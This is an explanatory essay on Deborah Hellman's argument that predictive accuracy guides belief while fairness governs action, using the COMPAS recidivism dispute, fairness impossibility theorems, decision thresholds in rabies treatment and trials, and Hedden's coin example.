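# Accuracy as a norm of belief and fairness as a norm of action: Deborah Hellman's argument about predictive decisions

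## The dispute over risk scores that the distinction answers

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have some trait or do something, such as carry a disease, default on a loan or commit another crime. Doctors, lenders and judges consult these scores when they decide whom to treat, lend to or release. The scores are imperfect, and their errors can fall more heavily on one social group than on another. Since about 2016, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued over what would make a score fair, in a field called algorithmic fairness. Much of their work consists of statistical tests of fairness.

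In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, responded to a dispute over a risk-scoring tool that many American courts use. She argued that one of the two best-known tests of whether such scores are fair bears on what we ought to believe about the person scored, whereas fairness usually concerns what we ought to do. If she is right, that test is a poor measure of fairness, though it may be useful in other ways.

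### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe (now Equivant) sold the tool, which is called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 items from the defendant's answers or criminal record. The items do not include race. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold or release people before trial.

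In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica charged that the COMPAS software was biased against black people. For *Machine Bias*, its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then checked who faced new charges over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they treated any score of 5 or above as a prediction of recidivism (reoffending) and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (44.9 percent) had scored 5 or above, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5 percent). The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who were arrested again, 47.7 percent had scored below 5, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants.

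Northpointe answered that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. In the company's view, the right test is whether a given score means the same thing whoever receives it, and COMPAS did well by that standard. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the Broward data for the Washington Post in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended. ProPublica's own tables also gave Northpointe some support, since 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants in the higher-risk categories reoffended.

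Some of the dispute was about method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had grouped "medium" scores with "high" ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the gap grew when only "high" scores counted, since black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled "high" risk. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified a more serious problem. The reporters had dropped people scored after 1 April 2014, who did not yet have two years of records, unless they had already reoffended. This wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error does not change ProPublica's false alarm figure, which comes only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the rate of missed reoffenders. But it does affect the 63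 and 59 percent above, as well as the many later papers that took reoffending rates from the same files.

The two sides were measuring different things, so none of this settles who was right. Northpointe looked at how often people with a given score went on to reoffend, while ProPublica looked at the scores that had been given to people who did or didn't reoffend.

### The measures on an invented disease test

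Hellman explains the statistics with a made-up example in which 100 people from each of two social groups, the Greens and the Blues, take a medical test for a disease.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tests positive (true positive) | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, tests positive (false positive) | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, tests negative (false negative) | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, tests negative (true negative) | 14 | 57 |
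| Base rate | 66/100 = .66 | 38/100 = .38 |
| Positive predictive value | 60/80 = .75 | 16/21 = .76 |
| Negative predictive value | 14/20 = .70 | 57/79 = .72 |
| False positive rate | 20/34 = .59 | 5/62 = .08 |
| False negative rate | 6/66 = .09 | 22/38 = .58 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the predicted trait. Greens are sicker than Blues, 66 percent against 38.

The *positive predictive value* is the share of people with a positive result who are sick, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of people with a negative result who are healthy. A test has *predictive parity* when its positive predictive value is the same in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) used this term for the property Northpointe had defended. Hellman also uses it more loosely, to mean that both predictive values are the same in each group. Her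 test nearly meets both conditions. A doctor who sees a positive result can be about 75 percent confident that the patient is sick without knowing the patient's colour.

The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people who wrongly test positive, and the *false negative rate* is the share of sick people who wrongly test negative. The false positive rate for Greens is .59, because 20 of the 34 healthy Greens test positive. This is easily confused with the share of Greens' positive results that are wrong, which is only a quarter (1 − the positive predictive value of .75). A test has what Chouldechova calls *error rate balance* when both error rates are the same across groups. This test is far from it. The false positive rate for Blues is only about one in twelve, and the test misses most sick Blues but very few sick Greens.

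Predictive parity has a finer-grained relative for scores with many levels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call a score *calibrated within groups* if, in each group, a fraction x of the people who receive a score of x turn out positive. Seven in ten Greens with a score of .7 should be sick, and likewise for the Blues. Chouldechova's weaker version requires only that the fraction at each score be the same in both groups. COMPAS roughly satisfies the weaker version but could hardly satisfy the stronger one, since its scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities.

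Calibration and predictive parity usually occur together, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose a score of 6 indicates the same risk in both groups, as does a score of 9, but most people above the cut-off scored 9 in the first group and 6 in the second. The score is calibrated in the weaker sense, yet a "high risk" label is more reliable in the first group. This cannot happen with a test that gives only a positive or negative result.

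Hellman then relabels the table. "Sick" becomes "will reoffend", a positive result becomes "high risk", the Greens become black prisoners up for parole, and the Blues become white prisoners up for parole. She stresses that the figures are made up. The gap in base rates is far wider than in the Broward data, where Chouldechova puts reoffending at 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Those rates are based on arrests, so if the police are quicker to arrest black offenders than white ones, the real gap differs from the recorded one. Hellman sets this worry aside and returns to it when she discusses fairness.

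### Why the two kinds of parity conflict

The obvious remedy would be to fix the test so that it passes on both counts. Chouldechova showed why this generally fails, with one line of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are sick, and the test catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are (1 − FNR)pN true positives. The other (1 − p)N are healthy, so there are FPR(1 − p)N false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Equating this to the ratio of the two counts and solving for FPR gives the identity. For the Greens, the three factors are .66/.34, or 1.94; .25/.75, or .33; and .91. Their product is .59, the value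 in the table.

If two groups have the same PPV, below 1, and the same FNR, and the test catches at least some of the sick, then the second and third factors are identical, and the false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as the first factor. That factor is the odds of being sick, 1.94 for Greens and .61 for Blues, so healthy Greens would get false alarms at more than three times the rate of healthy Blues, even though nobody designed the test to do this. The Broward figures show the same effect. If white defendants had the PPV and FNR that ProPublica found for black defendants but kept their own lower base rate, the identity would yield a false positive rate of about 27 percent for them, still far below the 45 percent for black defendants.

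Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that if each risk category has the same reoffending rate for black and white defendants, and black defendants reoffend more often overall, then a larger share of black defendants must be labeled high risk. In the Broward data, 58 percent were, compared with 33 percent of white defendants. Many people labeled high risk never reoffend, so black defendants who do not reoffend are also more likely to be labeled high risk than white defendants who do not.

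The identity does allow groups with different base rates to have equal error rates and equal PPV if nobody healthy ever tests positive. PPV is then 1, the middle factor is zero, and the base rate stops mattering. For example, a test that flags only unmistakable cases and catches exactly half of the sick in each group has a PPV of 1, no false positives and a false negative rate of one half for both groups. But a negative result is less reliable for Greens. Of the 67 Greens who test negative, 33 are sick, or 49 percent, compared with 19 of the 81 Blues who test negative, or 23 percent.

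Kleinberg and colleagues closed this gap by requiring calibration at every level of the score, low ones included. Alongside it they put two balance conditions: sick people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy people. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who are sick. Call that number μ, out of N, and let y be the average score of the sick and x the average score of the healthy. Then (N − μ)x + μy = μ, or, rearranged:

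x = [μ / (N − μ)] × (1 − y)

The bracketed term is again the odds of being sick. Two groups with different odds can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every sick person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0.

The theorem covers yes-or-no tests as a special case, and it applies whether a computer calculates the score or a judge estimates risk by instinct. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

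### A choice between two kinds of fairness

Most readers took the result to mean that one must choose between kinds of fairness. In a section headed "You can't be fair in both ways at the same time", Corbett-Davies and colleagues refer to Northpointe's "definition of fairness". Kleinberg explained in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (December 2016) that one cannot satisfy "both definitions of fairness" when base rates are unequal. Miconi's *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) sorted the common measures into three families and concluded that any imperfect, non-trivial predictor must be unfair by two of them.

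Researchers disagreed about which standard to choose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a rule equitable if a score of 7 meant one thing for black defendants and another for white ones, though they also thought the unequal error rates obliged officials to look for alternatives to money bail. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, with Moritz Hardt and Eric Price, instead proposed a definition of non-discrimination that requires equal error rates. Otherwise, Srebro told ProPublica, one group bears the burden of the algorithm's uncertainty. The same article reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that the error rates were equal for both races. A given score then no longer meant the same thing for both, but the share of correct predictions stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants.

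This way of talking has lasted. Technical papers now tend to call the predictive side "sufficiency" and the error-rate side "separation". In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett call these two fundamental criteria of fairness that conflict except in trivial cases. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) also presents them as different notions of fairness.

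The mathematics does not require this reading. Chouldechova warned that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend either side. Ben Green and Lily Hu went further, writing in 2018 that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes. The theorem establishes that certain ratios cannot all be equal at once. This shows a conflict within fairness only if each ratio measures fairness, a premise that Hellman disputes.

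### Hellman's answer and its premises

Hellman answers that the measure Northpointe favoured bears on what we ought to believe about a scored person, while the measure ProPublica favoured bears on what we ought to do. Since fairness usually concerns what we do, treating the two measures as rival conceptions of fairness is comparing "apples to oranges".

Her case, together with what she goes on to say about accuracy, rests on five premises:

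1. Measures of predictive accuracy guide belief. They tell us how confident to be that someone with a given score has the trait.
2. Belief and action answer to different considerations. Evidence settles what to believe, while what to do depends also on the costs of being wrong.
3. Fairness governs action.
4. A risk score belongs on the side of belief. It is information for a decision-maker, and no one has yet been treated well or badly just because it exists.
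5. Better accuracy also reduces unfairness, so the two goals can support each other.

Hellman qualifies several of her claims. She says that fairness "usually" relates to action, and she concedes that a test that is more accurate for one group than for another might be unfair, depending on the direction of its errors. She also does not fully side with ProPublica. She treats her own measure, which compares the ratio of the two error rates across groups, as a sign of possible unfairness, not a definition of it.

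Someone could accept that evidence settles what to believe and stakes settle what to do, and still hold that giving a person a score is already a way of treating them. A score that means different things for different groups could then be unfair before any judge has acted on it, and sorting the two measures into belief and action would not be enough to keep Northpointe's measure out of the debate about fairness. The premise about better accuracy depends less on the others. It is partly a prediction about what happens when tools improve, and it could be false even if Hellman is right about everything else.

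## How evidence settles belief and stakes settle action

Before comparing groups, Hellman asks what a doctor or a juror should make of a single uncertain claim, such as that a baby has rabies or that one man punched another. She uses these cases to support the premise that what we should believe and what we should do depend on different considerations.

### Norms of belief and norms of action

An *epistemic norm* is a standard for what to believe, such as truth or fit with the evidence. A *practical norm* is a standard for what to do, which depends on the advantages and disadvantages of acting and on what we owe to other people. Suppose someone offers you a thousand dollars to believe that the number of stars is even. The money might be a good reason to make yourself believe it, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist, but it isn't evidence that the number is even. Hellman starts from the ordinary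 view that evidence determines what we should believe, though some philosophers think that moral stakes can also bear on belief in subtler ways.

The simplest epistemic norm is the *truth norm*. As *Should You Believe the Truth?* states it, you ought to believe all and only truths. For credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, the norm requires a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Nobody could use this norm as a guide without already knowing everything. Philosophers therefore distinguish what you *objectively* ought to believe, which depends on the facts, from what you *subjectively* ought to believe, which depends on your evidence. If a baby has caught rabies but her doctor has no evidence of it, the doctor objectively ought to believe that she is infected but subjectively ought to doubt it.

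Many epistemologists treat respect for evidence as the best available means to true belief. *Should You Believe the Truth?* raises a problem for this view. Suppose there are nine bats in your attic and you don't believe it. Then the sentence "there are nine bats in my attic and I don't believe it" is true, so by the norm that you ought to believe what is true, you ought to believe it. But if you did, you would believe that there are nine bats, and the sentence would be false. The paper finds problems with other readings of the norm as well, and concludes that there are no objective epistemic norms.

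Hellman can probably accept that conclusion, though she would lose one tidy explanation of why evidence matters. The problem comes from beliefs about one's own beliefs. The paper argues that these are more common than they look, but a belief about whether a baby has rabies is not one of them. Hellman also needs only the subjective "ought", because her doctor and her juror have only evidence to rely on.

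Actions, like beliefs, have an objective and a subjective "ought". If the baby has not caught rabies, her doctor objectively ought to spare her the shots, even if the evidence makes it subjectively right to give them. A doctor who knew all the facts would believe the baby was healthy and send her home, so belief and action would always match. They diverge in Hellman's cases because the doctor and the juror are uncertain.

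### The accuracy of a belief and the accuracy of a test

The word "accurate" can describe one belief or a test's whole record, and the two are easy to confuse. In Hellman's disease example, 60 of the 80 Greens who test positive are sick, so a doctor who sees a Green patient's positive result should have a credence of .75 that the patient is sick. A common way to score a credence is its squared error, the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true or from 0 if it is false. If this patient is sick, the doctor's error is (1 − .75)² = .0625. If the patient is healthy, it is (0 − .75)² = .5625, which is nine times as large. The doctor reasons equally well in both cases, but her belief is much closer to the truth if the patient is sick.

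Over all 80 positive Greens, the average error is (60 × .0625 + 20 × .5625)/80 = .1875, and no other single credence would do better. To see why, suppose that a fraction f of a group is sick and the doctor has the same credence x about each member. Her average squared error is then:

f(1 − x)² + (1 − f)x² = (x − f)² + f(1 − f)

She cannot change the last term, which depends only on the group. The term before it is smallest when x equals f, so her average error is lowest when her confidence matches the test's record. If she rounded .75 up to 1, she would be exactly right about 60 of the 80 patients, but her average error would rise to .25.

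If a doctor knows only that a patient tested positive, she can base her confidence in the result on the test's record, but her belief about this patient may still be inaccurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness makes a similar observation about predictions of crime. If seven in ten people with a certain score reoffend, the score may be accurate even though a particular person with that score does not reoffend. The entry contrasts this with tools that report a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner. Those tools are simply right or wrong. But the difference seems to depend on whether the tool gives a yes-or-no answer or a probability, not on whether the fact is present or future. Whether someone is sick is a present fact, yet a credence of .75 that they are sick can only be closer to the truth or further from it.

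Hellman moves between credence and *outright belief*, which means simply taking a claim to be true. She writes that if a positive result is correct 99 percent of the time, she should believe what the test predicts. That is outright belief, whereas the doctor's .75 is a credence. The difference matters in her example of the doctor, whose advice seems to go against what the doctor believes.

### The bat and the punch

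In "Leslie, the Baby, and the Bat", Leslie finds a live bat in her house when her daughter is a baby, and the bat eventually leaves. The baby's doctor thinks the bat is unlikely to have bitten her without her waking and crying, and unlikely to have been rabid, since few bats are. The doctor recommends rabies shots anyway, because rabies kills unless it is treated very soon after exposure.

Hellman concludes that the doctor ought to believe that the baby does not have rabies and ought to treat the baby for it. These conclusions fit together if the doctor has a very low credence in rabies, because she can think infection very unlikely and still take the remaining chance seriously. They sound odd together if we think only of outright belief, since someone who took it as settled that the baby was healthy would have no reason to give the injections.

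American doctors do receive this advice. *If a bat is found in a room*, a page of vaccination guidance last reviewed in 2023, uses a sleeping baby as one of its examples and recommends treatment unless a test of the bat rules out rabies. In *Human Rabies Deaths*, Ireland, Fritz and colleagues (2026) give the reasons for caution: about 5 percent of the bats that American laboratories test for rabies have it, the disease is almost always fatal without timely treatment, and a bat's bite may leave no visible wound. They also describe two people who knew they had encountered a bat, did not seek treatment before falling ill, and died in 2024.

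In Hellman's other case, "Different Legal Standards", the belief stays the same and the decision changes. John is accused of punching Bill in the nose. Sue, a juror, hears the evidence and is 75 percent confident that he did it. If the state is prosecuting John for assault, Sue should vote to acquit, because she is not sure beyond a reasonable doubt. If Bill is suing John for damages, she should find John liable, because a civil claim needs only to be more likely true than not.

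Hellman argues that accurate belief is sometimes unnecessary for knowing what to do and sometimes not enough. In the bat case, the doctor may be quite unsure how likely rabies is and still know that she should treat. In the trial, even if Sue's 75 percent is exactly what the evidence supports, she cannot vote until she knows which standard applies.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder at his 1995 criminal trial but lost the civil suit that the victim's family brought. The parallel with Sue is loose because different juries decided the two cases. The same entry describes an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which courts use for serious civil questions such as whether to commit someone to hospital against their will. Some theorists put this standard at a probability of about .75 to .8, so Sue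 would be on the borderline.

Hellman attributes the difference between the standards to how bad each kind of mistake is. Most of us think it much worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go, but in a civil case the two errors seem about equally bad. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court gave the same explanation in *In re Winship* (1970), writing that the choice of a standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two kinds of error. Sue doesn't have to do this weighing herself, because the legal standard already reflects it.

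### The decision threshold

Hellman gives no formula, but standard decision theory supplies one that makes her informal claim exact. Let p be the decision-maker's credence that the person has the trait. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as treating a healthy baby or convicting an innocent man, and let C_FN be the cost of a false negative. If she acts, she is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she does not act, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

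p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which, solved for p, becomes

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the credence above which one should act as if the person has the trait. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table gives the threshold for a civil case, a criminal case and a disease like rabies. The ratio for the disease is invented for illustration.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Threshold |
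|---|---|---|---|
| Hold someone liable in a civil case | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = .5 |
| Convict someone of a crime | 10 | 1 | 10/11 ≈ .91 |
| Treat someone for a disease like rabies | 1 | 10,000 | 1/10,001 ≈ .0001 |

Sue's credence of .75 is above the civil threshold but below the criminal one. In the criminal case, if freeing a guilty man counts as a loss of 1 and convicting an innocent man as a loss of 10, a vote to convict has an expected loss of .25 × 10 = 2.5, compared with .75 for a vote to acquit. In the civil case, where the two errors count equally, the expected loss is .25 for holding John liable and .75 for letting him off.

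Hellman uses "cost" to cover personal and moral costs as well as financial ones. *Legal Probabilism* points out that this simple version of the formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, such as the good of convicting the guilty. We can include them by measuring the cost of each error as how much worse it is than the correct decision about the same person. The formula stays the same, though the numbers we put into it may change.

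The entry also reports that a threshold of .5 gives the lowest expected number of wrong verdicts, however the probabilities of guilt are distributed among defendants. If we only wanted verdicts to match the facts as often as possible, we would convict whenever guilt was more likely than not. With a higher threshold, we accept more mistakes in total in order to have fewer wrongful convictions, which are the worse kind. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which a juror cannot decide what to do on the basis of accuracy alone.

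### What Blackstone's ratio does and does not fix

The ten-to-one figure comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Hellman reads him as saying that a false conviction matters ten times as much as a false acquittal. Strictly, his words imply that it matters more than ten times as much, so .91 is the lowest threshold that fits them. *n Guilty Men* collects other writers' figures, which range from "a few" to a thousand. A figure of a thousand would put the threshold at about .999.

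Sue should acquit if a false conviction is more than three times as bad as a false acquittal, whatever the exact ratio. At exactly three times as bad, the threshold for conviction would equal her credence of .75, and any higher ratio raises the threshold above it.

With a threshold of 10/11, the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on the mix of defendants and need not be ten to one. Suppose 100 defendants each have a .95 probability of guilt and another 20 each have a .5 probability, and that these probabilities match the facts. Jurors who apply the threshold will convict the 100, of whom 5 are innocent, and acquit the 20, of whom 10 are guilty. They free two guilty people for each innocent person they convict, even though they treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. One therefore cannot infer how people weighed two errors just from how often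 each occurred.

Not everyone accepts that legal proof means passing a probability threshold. *Legal Probabilism* includes the alternative view that the side whose story best explains the evidence should win. Another view is that a verdict requires knowledge, which even a very high probability may not provide. On such views, the source of Sue's 75 percent could matter. Suppose she knows only that John was in a bar where three-quarters of the customers threw punches. Many people would hesitate to make him pay on that evidence, although the number is the same. The threshold formula may therefore be too simple for trials, because the only thing it uses from the evidence is the credence that the evidence supports. But these alternative theories would still have to explain why courts demand more proof to convict than to award damages, and the difference in stakes remains the obvious reason.

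### How much the doctor needs to know

In the bat case, Hellman thinks missing rabies would be so bad that the doctor hardly needs to know how likely it is that the baby is healthy. Hellman is right for a very wide range of credences. If missing a case of rabies is 10,000 times as bad as treating a healthy baby, the doctor should treat whether she puts the chance of rabies at one in ten or one in a thousand. But she still has to judge that the chance is above one in ten thousand, and that judgment is a belief about probability.

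Whether Leslie's doctor should treat can depend on how unlikely she thinks an "unlikely" bite is. In *Estimating the risk of rabies transmission to humans in the U.S*, a panel of experts put the chance of catching rabies from an untreated bat bite at .001. If that is right, and the doctor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the bat bit the baby, the risk is .0001, right at the threshold. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the risk is .00001 and she should not treat.

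Canada's National Advisory Committee on Immunization (NACI) came to doubt that treatment makes sense in such cases. From 1998 it had recommended shots for people who slept unattended in a room with a bat when nobody could rule out a bite. NACI's *Recommendations Regarding the Management of Bat Exposures to Prevent Human Rabies* (2009) limited that advice to people the bat had touched. A small child waking up upset would count as a sign of contact, but Leslie's baby apparently slept through the night and so would probably not get the shots. NACI (2026) revised other parts of its rabies guidance but left its advice on bats found in a room unchanged.

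The figures behind the change come from *Bats in the bedroom, bats in the belfry* (2009). In a survey covering 14,453 households, about one person in a thousand had slept in a room with a bat during the year without noticing any contact. Reported rabies cases from such nights came to one per 2.7 billion person-years. Doctors would therefore have to treat about 2.7 million people, a thousandth of 2.7 billion, to prevent one case. On the most cautious assumptions the number falls to 314,000, which is a risk of about 3 in a million. Even then, treatment would be justified only if a missed infection were about 314,000 times as bad as a needless course of shots, which is some thirty times the ratio of 10,000 to 1.

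NACI estimated that vaccine, immune globulin and bat tests would cost between 228 million and 2 billion Canadian dollars for each case prevented. That excludes staff time, which NACI put at the full-time work of at least 293 doctors, nurses and veterinarians. Yet the experts who estimated the risk from a bat's bite unanimously recommended treatment for a dog's bite, even though they put the risk at only 1 in 100,000. They overwhelmingly advised against treatment for exposures without a bite, such as a dog licking a hand, where they put the risk below one in a million. If they were weighing how likely each error was and how bad it would be, they must have thought a missed infection at least 100,000 times as bad as a needless course of treatment. The cautious Canadian figure lies between the risk they would treat and the risk they would not, so official advice unsurprisingly differs between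 countries.

Other officials seem to use a different threshold. Charniga, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Rabies and Implications for Postexposure Prophylaxis Administration in the US*, asked American public health officials whether they would recommend treatment in 24 imagined situations. From the answers, and without weighing any costs, they estimated a threshold of .0004 for the probability that the animal is rabid, not the probability that the patient will die. They also excluded encounters with bats in which nobody knew of any contact, so the figure cannot settle Leslie's case. Still, the study shows that officials can act on a threshold they may never have calculated.

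A known bat bite would have been a better example for Hellman than a bat in the house. The panel estimated that 999 in 1,000 people with such a bite would not catch rabies even without treatment, yet the experts would treat all of them. A doctor can be almost certain that a patient is not infected and still be right to treat. This principle holds even though the low risk in Leslie's case makes the doctor's advice disputable.

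Now suppose that someone had caught the bat and a laboratory had found no rabies. Under the *Rabies PEP Algorithm* (2026), a decision chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the doctor should then withhold or stop the shots. Rabies would be just as deadly and the shots just as unpleasant. Only the evidence has changed, and that reverses the decision. So the bat case shows that a doctor can act well without being confident that the patient is ill, but her decision should still depend on what she believes.

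Whether to look for more evidence is itself a practical question, because a test result is worth waiting for only if the wait is safe. After some exposures to a bat, NACI allows doctors to delay treatment for up to 48 hours while they wait for laboratory results, but not when the exposure involved the head, neck or hands.

Hellman warns against overstating her point and says that accurate beliefs are often important for decisions. Under the threshold formula, a mistaken belief changes a decision when it moves a person's confidence across the threshold. If Sue is 75 percent confident when the evidence supports only 65 percent, her mistake changes neither verdict, since both figures fall between the thresholds of .5 and .91. If she instead becomes 95 percent confident on the same evidence, she will vote to convict a man she ought to acquit, however well the law has weighed the two errors.

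## Whether equal predictive accuracy is a test of fairness

Leslie's doctor and Sue the juror each had only one person to consider. Disputes about fairness usually involve two groups, and a test may be more reliable for one than for the other. Hellman thinks that equal reliability, like reliability, mainly helps people decide what to believe. In her view, we can infer little about fairness from unequal reliability until we know in which direction the test errs.

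### What parity does for belief

Because Hellman's disease test is about equally reliable for Greens and Blues, a doctor doesn't need to know a patient's colour to interpret a positive result. Suppose instead that positive results were right 90 percent of the time for Greens and 60 percent for Blues, and that equal numbers of each tested positive. A doctor who knew the patient's colour would put the chance of disease at 90 percent for a Green and 60 percent for a Blue. A doctor who didn't know it could do no better than 75 percent, which is too low for Greens and too high for Blues.

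Predictive parity is therefore useful to people who, for practical or legal reasons, cannot distinguish between the groups. For example, a judge can usually see a defendant's race, but the law may forbid her to read a score differently because of it. Without parity, she knows less precisely how confident to be in a score. She still has to decide whom to release, and Hellman thinks most questions of fairness concern that decision.

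### An exam that measures women better than men

Hellman tests this view on a case called "Pedagogical Choice". A professor can write an exam with essay questions, multiple-choice questions or both. Essays would measure men's knowledge better than women's, while multiple-choice questions would measure women's knowledge better. The professor makes the exam three-quarters multiple choice, so a grade is better evidence of what a woman knows than of what a man knows.

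Hellman finds it hard to say whether this is unfair to anyone without knowing how the exam errs about men. It might grade them too high, grade them too low, or err equally in both directions. To see how much this matters, suppose 200 women and 200 men take the exam, half of each group is well prepared, and the only grades are pass and fail.

| | Well-prepared who pass (of 100) | Poorly prepared who pass (of 100) | Correct grades | Share of passes that are deserved |
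|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90/100 = .90 |
| Men, if errors are generous | 90 | 40 | 75% | 90/130 = .69 |
| Men, if errors are harsh | 60 | 10 | 75% | 60/70 = .86 |
| Men, if errors run both ways | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75/100 = .75 |

The exam grades 75 percent of the men correctly in every version, but 130 of them pass if the errors are generous and only 70 if they are harsh. The last column, the positive predictive value of a pass, is misleading because men and women are furthest apart on this measure when the errors favour men, and closest when 40 well-prepared men fail. Comparing the reliability of fails as well would reveal the problem, since only 69 percent of the men who fail under harsh grading deserve to, compared with 90 percent of the women. But surely harsh grading looks unfair because so many well-prepared men fail.

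Hellman imagines law students objecting that there must be *some* unfairness in being judged by a less accurate measure than other people. In the generous version of the example, a well-prepared man will probably pass, but so will 40 men who don't know the material, so his grade no longer sets him apart from them. Hellman agrees that this harms him, but replies that it also harms a well-prepared woman if readers of the grades cannot tell men from women. In the invented numbers, 230 people pass and 180 of them are well prepared, so an employer who sees only a pass should be 78 percent confident that the person is well prepared, whether man or woman.

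On this account, the man's real complaint is that the exam fails to separate well-prepared people from the rest. Hellman calls this a claim to the best available test. The claim is not about how men are treated compared with women, and she doubts that anyone has a legal or moral right to the best available test.

Her reply works only if the employer doesn't know the candidate's sex. An employer who knows it, and who knows how the exam performs, should be 90 percent confident that a woman who passed is well prepared, but 69 percent confident that a man who passed is. A well-prepared man is then worse off than an equally well-prepared woman with the same grade, and his complaint does rest on a comparison between the sexes. Hellman states the assumption openly, since the problem of interpreting unequal scores arises only for people who can't tell the groups apart. But most employers do know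 an applicant's sex, so her reply would often also need a rule against considering it.

Hellman concedes that unequal accuracy could be a form of unfairness, but adds that giving members of a group better scores than they deserve may well be less troubling than giving them worse ones.

Some philosophers would give the concession more weight than she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. They think we have reason to care about such a gap when past injustice helped to cause it. Suppose an exam measured women badly because the school had admitted only men for decades and had tried out the questions on them. Lazar and Stone could call the exam unfair even if women's scores were too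 high as often as they were too low.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general case for linking accuracy to fairness, though he first rejects most of the proposed links. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

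Each person in his example receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above .5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to do as well.

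Room A has 12 people with coins labelled .75 and 8 with coins labelled .125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled .6 and 10 with coins labelled .4. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, so in room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the second 10 do.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = .50 | 10/20 = .50 |
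| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = .75 | 6/10 = .60 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = .875 | 6/10 = .60 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = .30 | 4/10 = .40 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = .10 | 4/10 = .40 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = .20 | 8/20 = .40 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = .60 | 10/20 = .50 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 12/10 = 1.2 | 10/10 = 1 |
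| Average score of people whose coins land heads | .6875 | .52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | .3125 | .48 |

The scores are calibrated within each room because each score is the true chance of heads. The rooms differ on all ten other criteria, listed in the rows below the base rate. Unequal base rates, the usual source of such conflicts, cannot explain these differences.

Predictions are more accurate in room A because its coins are mostly lopsided and therefore easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even. The positive predictive value is the average label of the coins labeled above .5, which is .75 in room A and .6 in room B.

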